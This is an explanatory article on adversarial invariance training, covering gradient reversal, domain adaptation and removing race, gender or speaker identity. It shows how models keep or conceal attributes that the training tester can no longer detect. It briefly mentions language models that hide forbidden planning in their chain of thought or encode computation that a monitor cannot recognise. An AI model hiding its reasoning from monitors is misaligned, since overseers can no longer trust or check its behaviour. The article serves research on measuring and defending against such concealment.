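# How training for invariance can lead models to hide the features they use

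## What invariance training asks for, and when a feature counts as hidden

Invariance training is a family of methods for making a machine-learning model ignore a particular feature. A bank may want a credit model that ignores an applicant's race. A hospital may want software that reads scans equally well whichever machine took them, and a company that trains a language model may want it to stop using its written reasoning to plan how to cheat on a task. The developers choose or train a tester that detects the unwanted feature, and they penalise the model during training whenever the tester succeeds. Training then adjusts the model until the tester fails. However, researchers who checked with a second tester have often found the feature still present, and sometimes still affecting the model's decisions.

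Many of the models in question are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A classifier might predict whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether an X-ray shows disease. In a neural network classifier, the early stages, together called the encoder, turn the input into a list of numbers called the *representation*. The last stage uses this list to compute a probability for each category. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes the last stage as logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of some numbers and converts it into a probability. Training, rather than a person, determines what the numbers in the representation stand for. It makes many small adjustments to the network to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are.

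To make the representation ignore a protected attribute, such as the race of the person who wrote a text, developers usually add a second classifier. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, lay out the standard arrangement. The task classifier reads the representation and predicts what the developers want to know. A training adversary reads the same representation and tries to predict the protected attribute. The adversary learns to lower its own loss, while the encoder and the task classifier learn to lower

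task loss − λ × adversary's loss

where λ, the penalty strength, sets how much the adversary's failure is worth against success at the task. (In practice one trick does both jobs at once, by reversing the training signal on its way from the adversary back to the encoder.) When training ends, Elazar and Goldberg freeze the encoder and train a fresh classifier on its representations, again to predict the protected attribute. They call it the attacker. Unlike the adversary it has no influence on the encoder, which can no longer adapt to it.

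Developers want the representation Z to be invariant to the attribute A. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) defines this as p(z | a) = p(z) for every group a, meaning that the representation has the same distribution whichever group a person belongs to. A variant requires this only among people with the same true label. A representation may have hundreds of dimensions, which makes it hard to compare whole distributions, so developers instead penalise the success of one particular adversary, which is easy to measure.

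### Where the penalty can act

A penalty on the internal representation gives the strongest guarantee if it works. When Z is independent of A, anything computed from Z alone is also independent of A. Parikh and colleagues use this to show that exact invariance ensures demographic parity, meaning that every group receives positive decisions at the same rate. The guarantee also covers classifiers built later, which is useful to an organisation that wants to share a cleaned-up version of its data.

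Developers can also leave the representation alone and penalise the model's output, for instance the gap between its approval rates for men and women. Equal approval rates don't limit what the representation contains, and a model may well reach them by inferring each person's group and correcting for it.

The penalty can also apply to an intermediate output that a person or program can inspect, such as an image that another network will turn into a second image. Another example is a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, when a monitor reads the text and flags forbidden content. The tester mostly judges how the intermediate output looks, but the next stage of the model receives the exact pixels or words, including details that don't affect how it looks.

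### Leakage, reliance and concealment

Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has *leaked* if a classifier trained on the representation can predict it at better than chance. Researchers call such a classifier a *probe*. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the difficulty of interpreting probe scores. Probes recover a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights. In one control, Hewitt and Liang randomised the labels so that a probe could score well only by memorising them, and flexible, non-linear probes did rather well. A high score can therefore reflect the probe as well as the model, so an attribute should count as leaked only if a probe can predict it on examples it has not seen, and do so better than a sensible baseline.

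Even a clean result of that sort leaves open whether the model does anything with the information. *Reliance* is the stronger property: change the feature, and the output changes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a tiny network that separates the two. It takes three whole numbers i, j and k and has three internal units. The first holds i + j, the second i + j + k, and the third holds k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe on the third unit reads off k perfectly, and a probe on the first reads off i + j. Yet anyone could overwrite both units with nonsense and the output would stay the same. (The network does use k, but through the second unit, which is a reminder that an intervention has to hit the right place.)

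Larger networks also contain this kind of leftover information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for inspecting networks, warns that a representation can hold information from earlier processing that no later stage uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a successful probe as a hypothesis that must then be confirmed by intervening on the network.

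When a concept is correlated with the main task, a probe can predict the concept from a representation that doesn't encode it. In an experiment with synthetic text, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) examined a representation that kept the feature needed for the main task but lacked the feature behind a concept. When the two features were uncorrelated in the data, a probe for the concept scored about 50%, as it should. Its score rose with the correlation, because the task feature predicted the concept. Parikh and colleagues make the same point about medicine. If a disease is more common in one group, a representation that encodes only the disease will still predict the group to some extent. Someone could exploit this leakage, but it is poor evidence that the model represents group membership itself.

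Below, *concealment* means that the model relies on a feature and the tester used in training can no longer detect it. This gives us three questions to ask about any case.

1. Did the tester used in training stop detecting the feature?
2. Could another tester recover it?
3. Did the model's decisions depend on it?

If the answers to the first two questions are yes and the answer to the third is no, the result is leakage, which may matter for privacy but does not affect the model's decisions. If all three answers are yes, the result is concealment. A no to the second question is harder to interpret, because the feature may be gone or the second tester may also have been too weak to find it. An experimenter can in principle skip that question and answer the third directly by altering the feature in the input and checking whether the output changes. For written reasoning, the equivalent is to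 alter the part of the text that carries the feature and check whether the answer changes. If it does, that part of the text is load-bearing.

A model can conceal a feature without planning to. Suppose the protected attribute helps with the task. Removing it from the representation defeats the adversary but makes the task classifier worse. Re-encoding it in a form that the task classifier can decode but the adversary cannot also defeats the adversary, and it gives a lower total loss because the task classifier performs as well as before. Optimisation can therefore find such an encoding if small steps lead to it, even if the model has no representation of the adversary.

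The proviso matters because what a network retains depends partly on its earlier training. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on a task in which the input is a checkerboard of red and green squares plus two coloured targets, and the correct output is the direction of the target that matches the board's dominant colour. Once a network has computed the direction, the colour is no longer needed. Networks that started from random weights ended up with almost no recoverable colour information in the last layer, even though nothing penalised it. Networks that were first trained to name the colour, for 20 passes through the data, kept some of that information after switching to the direction task. So a useless feature can disappear without a penalty, or persist because of earlier training.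 An auditor can learn little from either outcome about a feature that is both useful and penalised.

### An attribute in two coin flips

The smallest example of a hidden feature uses a representation of two independent fair random bits. The attribute is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone helps predict the attribute, but the two together determine it.

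| First bit | Second bit | Attribute | Best logistic regression | Network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

Suppose the tester is a logistic regression trained with log loss, the usual choice. Log loss is −log₂ of the probability the classifier gave to the true answer, so a 50/50 guess has a loss of exactly 1 bit. When all the weights are zero, the tester predicts 50% for every row. The error (predicted probability minus truth) is then +½ in the two rows where the bits match and −½ in the two where they differ. The slope of the loss with respect to the first bit's weight is the average of error times bit. Only the last two rows have a first bit of 1, and their errors cancel, so this slope is zero. The same happens for the second bit, and the slope for the constant term is zero because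 all four errors cancel. Since the log loss of a logistic regression is convex, a point where every slope is zero is a minimum, so the tester can do no better than predicting 50% every time.

A network with one hidden layer can compute XOR. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, one hidden unit computes the sum of the bits, another computes the sum minus 1 (or zero, if that is negative), and the output is the first unit minus twice the second. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

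(The result depends on the scoring rule. A straight-line rule that answers 1 whenever at least one bit is 1 gets three rows out of four right, so a tester chosen for accuracy would notice something. Log loss averages that advantage away, because no set of weights can be confident about the three rows without being badly wrong about the fourth.)

If the logistic regression is the training adversary, it stays at 50/50 and the penalty produces no further change. A task classifier with a hidden layer, given the same two bits, can still base every decision on the attribute. The answer to all three questions is then yes.

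Real adversaries usually have hidden layers and would detect an exclusive-or. But every tester has some limit, and *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) builds a general theory on that fact. Its motivating example is a set of intercepted encrypted messages. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they contain almost none for an analyst without the key. The paper therefore defines information relative to a family of predictors, as the drop in the family's best achievable log loss when its predictors can see the data. In the coin example, this quantity is 0 bits for logistic regressions and 1 bit for networks with a hidden layer. Unlike Shannon's measure, it can increase when the data is processed, for example by decryption.

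### How much a tester's score proves

Shannon's measure is still the one that settles whether anything remains. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about the attribute before anyone looks at the representation, 1 bit for an attribute that splits the population in half. H(A|Z) is the uncertainty left to an ideal observer who has seen the representation. The mutual information I(Z;A) is the difference between them. Nobody can compute it directly for a large network, but any tester gives a bound on it. The tester's average log loss, or cross-entropy, equals H(A|Z) plus a term for how far its probabilities stray from the true ones. That term is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never smaller than H(A|Z), and

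I(Z;A) ≥ H(A) − (tester's cross-entropy)

Kleinman and colleagues prove this in a few lines, and so do Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. For a balanced binary attribute, a tester with a loss of 0.95 bits shows that the representation contains at least 0.05 bits about the attribute, whatever later tests find (assuming enough unseen examples to measure the loss reliably). A tester at chance has a loss of 1 bit, which gives a bound of 0, and that bound holds for any representation. In the coin example, the logistic regression has a loss of 1 bit even though the representation contains the full bit.

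A tester can do worse than chance by being confidently wrong half the time. Its loss is then above 1 bit, so the bound is negative and no more informative than a bound of zero. If a tester is wrong nearly all the time, though, its answers still reveal the attribute, and the user can recover it by flipping them.

Adversarial training rewards the encoder for raising the adversary's loss, which lowers a lower bound on the information. Guaranteeing removal would require lowering an upper bound. Gupta and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with the approach. They add that the adversary typically gets only one or a few training steps per round, so it may not even be the strongest adversary its architecture allows. *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) notes that the adversary's loss has no upper limit and that the optimisation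 degenerates as the penalty strength λ grows. The encoder can keep being rewarded for making the adversary more confidently wrong, even when this no longer removes information.

Gupta and colleagues also found the problem in practice. They tested two adversarial methods whose developers had reported near-perfect invariance to gender on a 1994 census dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the finished representations, and it could not predict gender at all. They then rescaled each number in the representation to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a routine step, and trained the same architecture again. This time it could predict gender. Rescaling adds no information, and a network could do the equivalent in its first layer, so the first classifier must have failed because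 training did not find a solution that existed. Giving the adversary a built-in rescaling step during training made little difference.

So the answer to the first two questions is yes. The evidence on the third is suggestive. Some income classifiers built on these representations showed a larger gap between men and women than an ordinary network trained without a fairness constraint, but proxies, which are permitted inputs that carry information about gender, can also cause such a gap.

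The penalty still has some use. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a plain logistic regression could still recover considerable information about the protected attributes after adversarial training, but in most cases it recovered less as the adversary's weight increased. Gupta and colleagues' method replaces the adversary with an upper bound on the mutual information, and they prove that a low value limits the difference in outcome rates for any classifier later trained on the representation.

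### Seven cases

The table lists seven settings in which researchers applied a penalty of this kind or examined what a model could hide from a tester. The oldest is domain adaptation, where the model should ignore the source of the data, such as the collection an image came from.

| Case | What draws the penalty | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | An adversary's success at telling which domain an input came from | Representation |
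| Tweet classifiers | An adversary's success at predicting the author's race, gender or age | Representation |
| Chest X-ray and tabular models | Information about sex or race | Representation |
| Classifiers with equal-outcome constraints | Differences between groups in the decisions they receive | Output |
| Image translator | Maps that a tester can tell from real ones | Visible intermediate product: an image |
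| Language models with penalised reasoning | Forbidden words in the chain of thought | Visible intermediate product: written reasoning |
| Language models computing inside ordinary text | Text in which a monitor can recognise the computation | Visible intermediate product: written text |

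## Domain adaptation with a reversed gradient

Developers often have labelled data from one setting and need a model for another. A team might train a digit reader on computer-generated numbers and use it on photographs of house numbers, or train a pneumonia detector on one hospital's scans for use at another. The labelled data come from the *source domain*, and the model will be used in the *target domain*. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developers also have unlabelled inputs from the target domain. A network trained only on the source domain may rely on details that predict the label only there, such as a scanner's contrast settings.

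*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) proposed making the two domains indistinguishable inside the network. Two components use the encoder's representation: a label predictor, which performs the task, and a domain classifier, which predicts which domain the input came from. The domain classifier is the training adversary, and the domain is the protected attribute. According to *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey of models that interpret brain-wave recordings, this is still the most common adversarial way to make such models insensitive to which person a recording came from.

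### One training step

The objective is

E = label loss on source examples − λ × (domain loss on source examples + domain loss on target examples)

where each loss is an average. This is the objective from the previous section with the domain loss as the adversary's loss: the encoder and the label predictor lower E, while the domain classifier lowers its own loss.

Neural networks learn by backpropagation. After computing an output, the training program works backwards through the network to calculate the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each number in the network changed slightly. Ganin and colleagues put a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The domain classifier therefore learns normally, while the reversed gradient pushes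 the encoder to increase the domain classifier's loss.

Suppose a toy encoder outputs a single number, z = 1, for a source example whose correct label is 1. The label predictor and the domain classifier are both logistic regressions with a weight of 1, and each gives a probability of 0.73 to its correct answer, "1" for the label and "source" for the domain. Both losses have a slope of 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 with respect to z, so a larger z would reduce both. The two classifiers increase their weights slightly and become more confident. The encoder receives −0.27 from the label predictor and, after the reversal, +0.27λ from the domain classifier. If λ is 0.5, the sum is about −0.13, so z still grows, but at half the speed. If λ is 1, the two signals cancel. If λ is 2, z shrinks, even though this makes the label prediction worse.

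A real training step does this for a batch of images, half from each domain. The target images have no labels, so they contribute only to the domain loss. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues started λ at 0 and raised it towards 1, reaching 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point. Starting with a low λ reduces the effect of the domain classifier's noisy early signals on the encoder.

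### The bound behind the method

The idea comes from a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2006. Leaving out terms that shrink as the amount of data grows, it states

target error ≤ source error + divergence between the domains + β

The divergence is twice the largest difference, across a family of classifiers, between how often a classifier outputs "1" on the source and how often it does so on the target. If no classifier in the family can tell the domains apart, the divergence is zero. β is the lowest combined error that a single classifier in the family could achieve on the two domains. Developers can measure the source error, and they can estimate the divergence by training a domain classifier. They can't measure β without target labels, so the method lowers the first two terms and relies on the third being small.

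Ganin and colleagues state that this guarantee holds only if the family of domain classifiers includes every function that the label predictor could compute. The coin-flip example breaks this condition because its task classifier had a hidden layer and could compute an exclusive-or, which its logistic-regression adversary could not. Even with the right architecture, a domain classifier estimates the divergence well only if training finds a good solution. Gupta and colleagues found this weakness in census models.

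### Perfect alignment with every target prediction wrong

β can also change during training. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example with one-dimensional inputs. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and their label is 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and their label is 1 below 1½. A simple rule gets everything right: answer 1 if the input lies between −½ and 1½. So β starts at zero.

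If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly.

| Domain | Input | Representation | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Source | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Target | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Target | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

No domain classifier, however powerful, can beat chance on this representation. But the correct labels for the two domains are opposite at every point, so each prediction is right for only one domain, and a label predictor's two error rates always add up to 1. A predictor with no source errors is wrong on every target input. β has risen from 0 to 1, although none of the quantities the developers can measure has got worse.

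The encoder removed the domain information instead of hiding it, and the label predictor needed that information. Zhao and colleagues add the missing condition in their own bound, whose third term measures how much the correct labelling rules of the two domains disagree. In this example, that term is 1 when applied to the representation.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reached similar conclusions at the same time, with an example that connects to the coin flips. The inputs are points in a square centred on zero. The source fills the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and the target fills the other two. Each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both domains, so an encoder can achieve perfect invariance by keeping either one. Suppose the correct label is 1 when the first coordinate is positive. In the source, this is the same as the second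 coordinate being negative, so both encoders allow perfect source accuracy, but the one that keeps the second coordinate gets every target point wrong. (If the encoder keeps both coordinates, the domain is the exclusive-or of their signs. A logistic-regression adversary would stay at chance on a representation that fully determines the domain.)

### What complete removal costs

These examples depend on a particular encoder. Zhao and colleagues also prove a result that applies to every encoder when the domains have different proportions of each label. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The proof takes three steps:

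1. A label predictor can't push two distributions further apart, so its predictions in the two domains are at most as far apart as the representations.
2. Within one domain, the distance between the predictions and the true labels is at most the square root of the error rate.
3. Going from the source labels to the source predictions, then to the target predictions and the target labels, can't be shorter than going directly.

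Together these give

distance between labels ≤ distance between representations + √(source error) + √(target error)

and, whenever the labels are further apart than the representations,

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (distance between labels − distance between representations)²

Suppose 10% of the scans at one hospital show pneumonia and 50% at another. The label distance is 0.38, so under perfect alignment the bound gives a minimum of 0.07 for the sum of the two error rates. The sum must actually be at least 0.4, because a predictor that reads an invariant representation calls the same share of scans positive at both hospitals, and that share can't be both 10% and 50%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose. It gives zero for their own one-dimensional example, where the label proportions match and the errors add up to 1.

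We can now see why a training objective may favour incomplete removal. Suppose that the developers have labels from both hospitals and an equal number of scans from each, and that the scan always reveals the diagnosis. The loss is the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss, in bits. Consider three encoders:

| What the representation contains | Task loss | Adversary's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
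| The diagnosis, in plain form | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85λ |
| Nothing that depends on the hospital | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 − λ |
| The diagnosis, in a form only the label predictor can decode | 0 | 1 | −λ |

The first encoder reveals a little about the hospital, because a positive diagnosis makes the second hospital more likely. The second encoder does as well as exact invariance allows, but 40% of the scans at each hospital share a code that means "healthy" at one and "diseased" at the other, and the label loss on each of those scans is a full bit. It beats the first encoder only if λ is above about 2.7. The third encoder beats both at any positive λ, but it works only if the label predictor can compute something that the adversary has not learned to compute. The condition set by Ganin and colleagues is meant to rule this out, but an undertrained adversary makes it possible again.

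*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* uses the same conflict between invariance and task error to explain why attributes remained recoverable. The argument also applies to fairness when groups of patients have different rates of disease. If the label proportions match across domains and the domain doesn't help with the task, removing domain information completely need not increase task error.

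In unsupervised adaptation the incentive is weaker, because the training loss doesn't include target errors. An encoder can align the domains and keep its source accuracy while its target accuracy falls. Zhao and colleagues looked for this in three digit-image datasets with different proportions of each digit. In all four source-target pairs they plotted, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't isolate label proportions as the cause. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls the standard approach "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ, and proposes aligning the representations within each class instead.

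### Known and unknown speakers

The clearest early test of whether gradient reversal removes the information its adversary can no longer find comes from speech recognition. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) studied a system in which a phone would run the encoder and send only the representation to a server, which would work out the words. They wanted the representation to hide who was speaking. They trained a recogniser on 960 hours of audiobooks, then continued training with gradient reversal on a subset with 251 speakers, against an adversary trained to identify the speaker.

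They tested the result in two ways. In the closed-set test, the adversary had to identify which of the 251 training speakers had produced a new recording. They first froze the encoder and trained the adversary for five more passes through the data, so that its score would not just reflect poor training. The open-set test was speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. It used 29 people who were new to the adversary, and a standard speaker-recognition system trained on the representations. The system's equal error rate is its error rate at the threshold where it accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine speakers. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower rate means less privacy.

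| Representation | Closed-set accuracy | Open-set equal error rate | Words transcribed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audio features | 93.1% | 5.7% | – |
| Encoder, no adversary | 46.3% | 23.1% | 10.9% |
| Encoder, penalty strength 0.5 | 6.4% | 22.0% | 12.5% |
| Encoder, penalty strength 2 | 2.5% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

The adversary reduced speaker identification close to chance (0.4%) on the closed-set test, but it made people slightly easier to recognise on the open-set test. Training for speech recognition alone had already done far more for privacy than the adversary did.

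Srivastava and colleagues suggest several explanations, including too few speakers, too small an adversary, and training the adversary to name speakers rather than compare them. The two tests differ in all of these respects, so the experiment can't separate the explanations. It does answer the first two questions, because the training tester largely stopped detecting the speaker while another tester could still recognise people. It doesn't answer the third, whether the model relies on the speaker information, because the experimenters didn't, for instance, change the voice while keeping the words the same and check whether the transcript changed.

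Gradient reversal may lead an encoder to hide features because it rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong, without specifying how. *Speaker-Invariant Affective Representation Learning via Adversarial Training* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2019) points out that the encoder can succeed by making each speaker look like another who sounds similar. The adversary then names the wrong person, but the representation still narrows the speaker down to a few voices. Li, Tu and colleagues instead reward the encoder when the adversary spreads its probability evenly over all the speakers. On a dataset of emotional speech, this raised emotion-recognition accuracy for unseen speakers to 59.9%, against 58.5% with gradient reversal and 57.5% with no adversary. Their evidence that identity was removed is a plot in which the recordings of two unseen speakers overlap, which is weaker than showing that a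 new classifier can't recover identity. *SISER* (2026) adopts the even-spread target and also argues that earlier adversaries were too shallow to detect all the speaker information.

### Fresh testers in 2026

More recent experiments have trained a new classifier on a frozen encoder, which makes their results easier to interpret. In *Multi-Party Backchannel Prediction*, Hafsati and Loughzali (2026) trained a model to predict when someone listening in a meeting will say "mm-hm" or "yeah". They suspected that it was recognising individual listeners instead of learning general cues, so they added an adversary trained to identify which of 146 people was listening. They warn that the adversary's accuracy is an unreliable measure, since it can fall to chance while the listener's identity can still be recovered. So after training, they fitted a new network with the adversary's architecture to the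 frozen representations and tested it on recordings of the same people in other meetings.

*NeuroPriv* (Gomasta, Chhaglani and Shenoy, 2026) used brain-wave recordings of 36 people who were either resting or doing mental arithmetic. It trained an encoder to preserve the difference between rest and arithmetic while hiding gender, age group and identity from three adversaries. It then trained three other types of classifier on the representations and reported the strongest attack in each case. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) trained an encoder on unlabelled chest X-rays from two American collections, with an adversary that tried to tell the collections apart. It then tested the encoder with a new classifier, a logistic regression.

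| Experiment | Attribute | Fresh tester, no adversary | Fresh tester, after adversarial training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafsati and Loughzali | Listener (146 people) | 69.9% | 55.1% | 0.7% |
| Gomasta and colleagues | Person (36 people) | 69.2% | 20.6% | 2.8% |
| Gomasta and colleagues | Age group (three groups) | 78.9% | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Gomasta and colleagues | Gender | 85.8% | 56.3% | 50% |
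| Bouaziz and Chebouba | X-ray collection (two) | 98.9% | 85.0% | 50% |

The adversary removed some information in every row, but a new tester still beat chance each time. The amount left varies widely. The meeting figures are for the strongest penalty; at a tenth of that strength, accuracy fell only from 69.9% to 68.6%.

None of these experiments establishes reliance. Hafsati and Loughzali come closest, because their model's predictions for new listeners got worse as they suppressed identity more strongly, and they conclude that identity is entangled with useful cues. But the effect was tiny. AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, stayed between 0.733 and 0.739 across all penalty strengths, and three runs that differ only in random seed can vary by almost that much. In the X-ray experiment, the adversary didn't reliably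 help the model on a third collection. Average AUROC for pneumonia fell from 0.78 to 0.72, but the results varied so much between runs that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

The choice of tester also matters after training. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026) examined skin-lesion models, including one trained with gradient reversal. Eight scoring methods that were not trained on domain labels, most of which measure how far an image's representation lies from others, failed to separate two image collections, with an average AUROC of about 0.41. On the same representations from the gradient-reversal model, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine both reached 0.72, and a random forest, which can detect non-linear patterns, reached 0.81. An auditor using only the eight scores could have concluded that the model no longer encoded where an image came from.

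### Where removal held up

Ganin and colleagues trained small networks to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product, such as books, and tested them on reviews of another, such as electronics. They then trained new linear classifiers to identify the product type from the networks' representations. These classifiers did worse than ones trained on the raw text features or on the representations of a network trained without an adversary. The adversarial training had therefore made product type harder for a linear classifier to identify. But the adversary in this experiment was also linear, and the test couldn't have detected information in a non-linear form.

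Gomasta and colleagues' gender result is stronger, because they tried several types of attacker and the best scored only 56.3%. Accuracy at telling rest from arithmetic fell only slightly, from 78.8% to 78.1%. Even so, their identity attacker suggests that a little more information about gender remained than the 56.3% indicates. It named the right person 20.6% of the time. If its wrong guesses were unrelated to gender, predicting gender from the person it named would be correct about 60% of the time.

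*Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) reports that a small add-on trained with gradient reversal suppressed signals of which hospital an image came from in the output of large pathology models, while largely preserving information about disease.

Gradient reversal can also be useful when nobody knows how much information it removed. In *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal*, Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026) used it to train a detector of synthetic speech. In their training data, most groups of similar voices contained only fake recordings, so a detector could do well by recognising voices. Gradient reversal lowered the equal error rate on nine other datasets combined from 13.7% to 11.4%, and further limiting the information that reached the speaker branch lowered it to 10.2%. An earlier version, whose adversary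 learned only from the speakers in the spoofing data, had an error rate of 12.8%. The newer adversary learned from a network trained on 5,994 speakers, and the improvement fits the suspicion of Srivastava and colleagues that 251 speakers were too few. Better performance on new datasets is indirect evidence that the detector relied on voices and that gradient reversal made it do so less, but the error rate doesn't measure how much speaker information is left.

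## Tweet classifiers trained to ignore race, gender and age

Researchers also used gradient reversal to make text classifiers ignore who wrote the text. According to Elazar and Goldberg, earlier work on private text representations reported only the training adversary's accuracy and never trained a second classifier as a check. In their 2018 experiments on tweets, they trained second classifiers, which recovered race, gender and age from encoders even though the training adversaries' accuracy was close to chance.

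### Tweets, tasks and labels

Elazar and Goldberg were interested in decisions such as credit ratings and hiring, but they found no public dataset with the labels they needed, so they chose two tasks whose labels they could extract from tweets. For the sentiment task, they deleted the emojis from each tweet, and the classifier had to predict whether the emojis had been positive or negative. For the mention task, they deleted every @-name, and the classifier had to predict whether the tweet had contained one. Neither task is inherently connected to race, gender or age.

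The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets, whose creators had estimated race from each author's location and words. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets classified with over 80% confidence as African-American English or Standard American English, and used the two categories as proxies for Black and white authors. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that these labels reflect dialect and that the people who wrote the tweets did not report their own race. Text therefore predicts the labels unusually well. The labels for gender and age (18–34 or 35 and over) came from 436 Twitter users whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn.

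Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets for testing. Each task class contained equal numbers of tweets from both groups, so guessing gives 50% accuracy on every label, and knowing the group doesn't help with the task.

The encoder was a one-layer LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a running summary. The final summary, a list of 300 numbers, was the representation. The adversary was a network with one hidden layer. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained afterwards on the same tweets, with the encoder frozen. This is a hard test for the attacker because the adversarial training was supposed to remove information about race, gender or age from the representations of those same tweets.

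### What the attacker recovered

A network trained directly to predict race from the tweets got 83.9% right. The attacker got 64.5% from an encoder trained only on sentiment, so the encoder had kept some race information with no obvious use for predicting sentiment. DeepMoji, a widely used encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, leaked much more. An attacker identified race from its representations 84.7% of the time.

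Adding an adversary reduced the leakage in all four settings:

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 points | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 points | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 points | 77.5%, 75.6% |
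| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 points | 74.7%, 72.5% |

In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy dropped early in training and then fluctuated around chance. After 50 passes through the data, it was 49.0%, while the attacker reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

Measured from 50%, race leakage fell by 59% in the sentiment task and 39% in the mention task, but gender leakage fell by only 16%.

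An accuracy of 56% may look harmless. It shows only that each tweet's representation contains at least about 0.01 bits about race. But someone with many tweets from the same person could combine the guesses. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets would be right almost 90% of the time. (One person's tweets resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower.)

### Stronger adversaries

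Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They gave it up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, varied the penalty strength λ, and trained several adversaries at once from different random starting weights.

They also repeated the sentiment experiment on unbalanced data, where race helps predict sentiment. In their example, one group writes 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones. They still trained and tested the attacker on balanced data, so that it couldn't score well just by inferring race from sentiment.

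The table shows how far the attacker's accuracy is from 50%, in percentage points, for some of the settings. The race columns are for the sentiment task, and the other two are for the mention task.

| Adversary | Race, balanced | Race, unbalanced | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 23.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Standard (300 units, λ = 1) | 6.0 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 units | 7.1 | 18.4 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
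| 8,000 units | 7.1 | 18.7 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| λ = 3 | 10.2 | 12.0 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| λ = 5 | task not learned | task not learned | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| Two adversaries | 7.4 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Five adversaries | 4.8 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

No setting stopped the leakage. Using five adversaries worked best overall, but accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten adversaries the model never learned the task. On the unbalanced data, every adversary larger than the standard one left more leakage, 13.8 to 19.4 points compared with 10.6. Elazar and Goldberg don't explain this. They report one figure per setting, without error bars, so differences of a point or two may be noise, but these are at least 3.2 points.

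Several other changes did no better: resetting the adversary's weights at intervals, training it before the encoder began to respond, adding hidden layers, and randomly switching off parts of the representation during training. Combining larger adversaries, higher penalties and ensembles didn't help either.

### Where the information was

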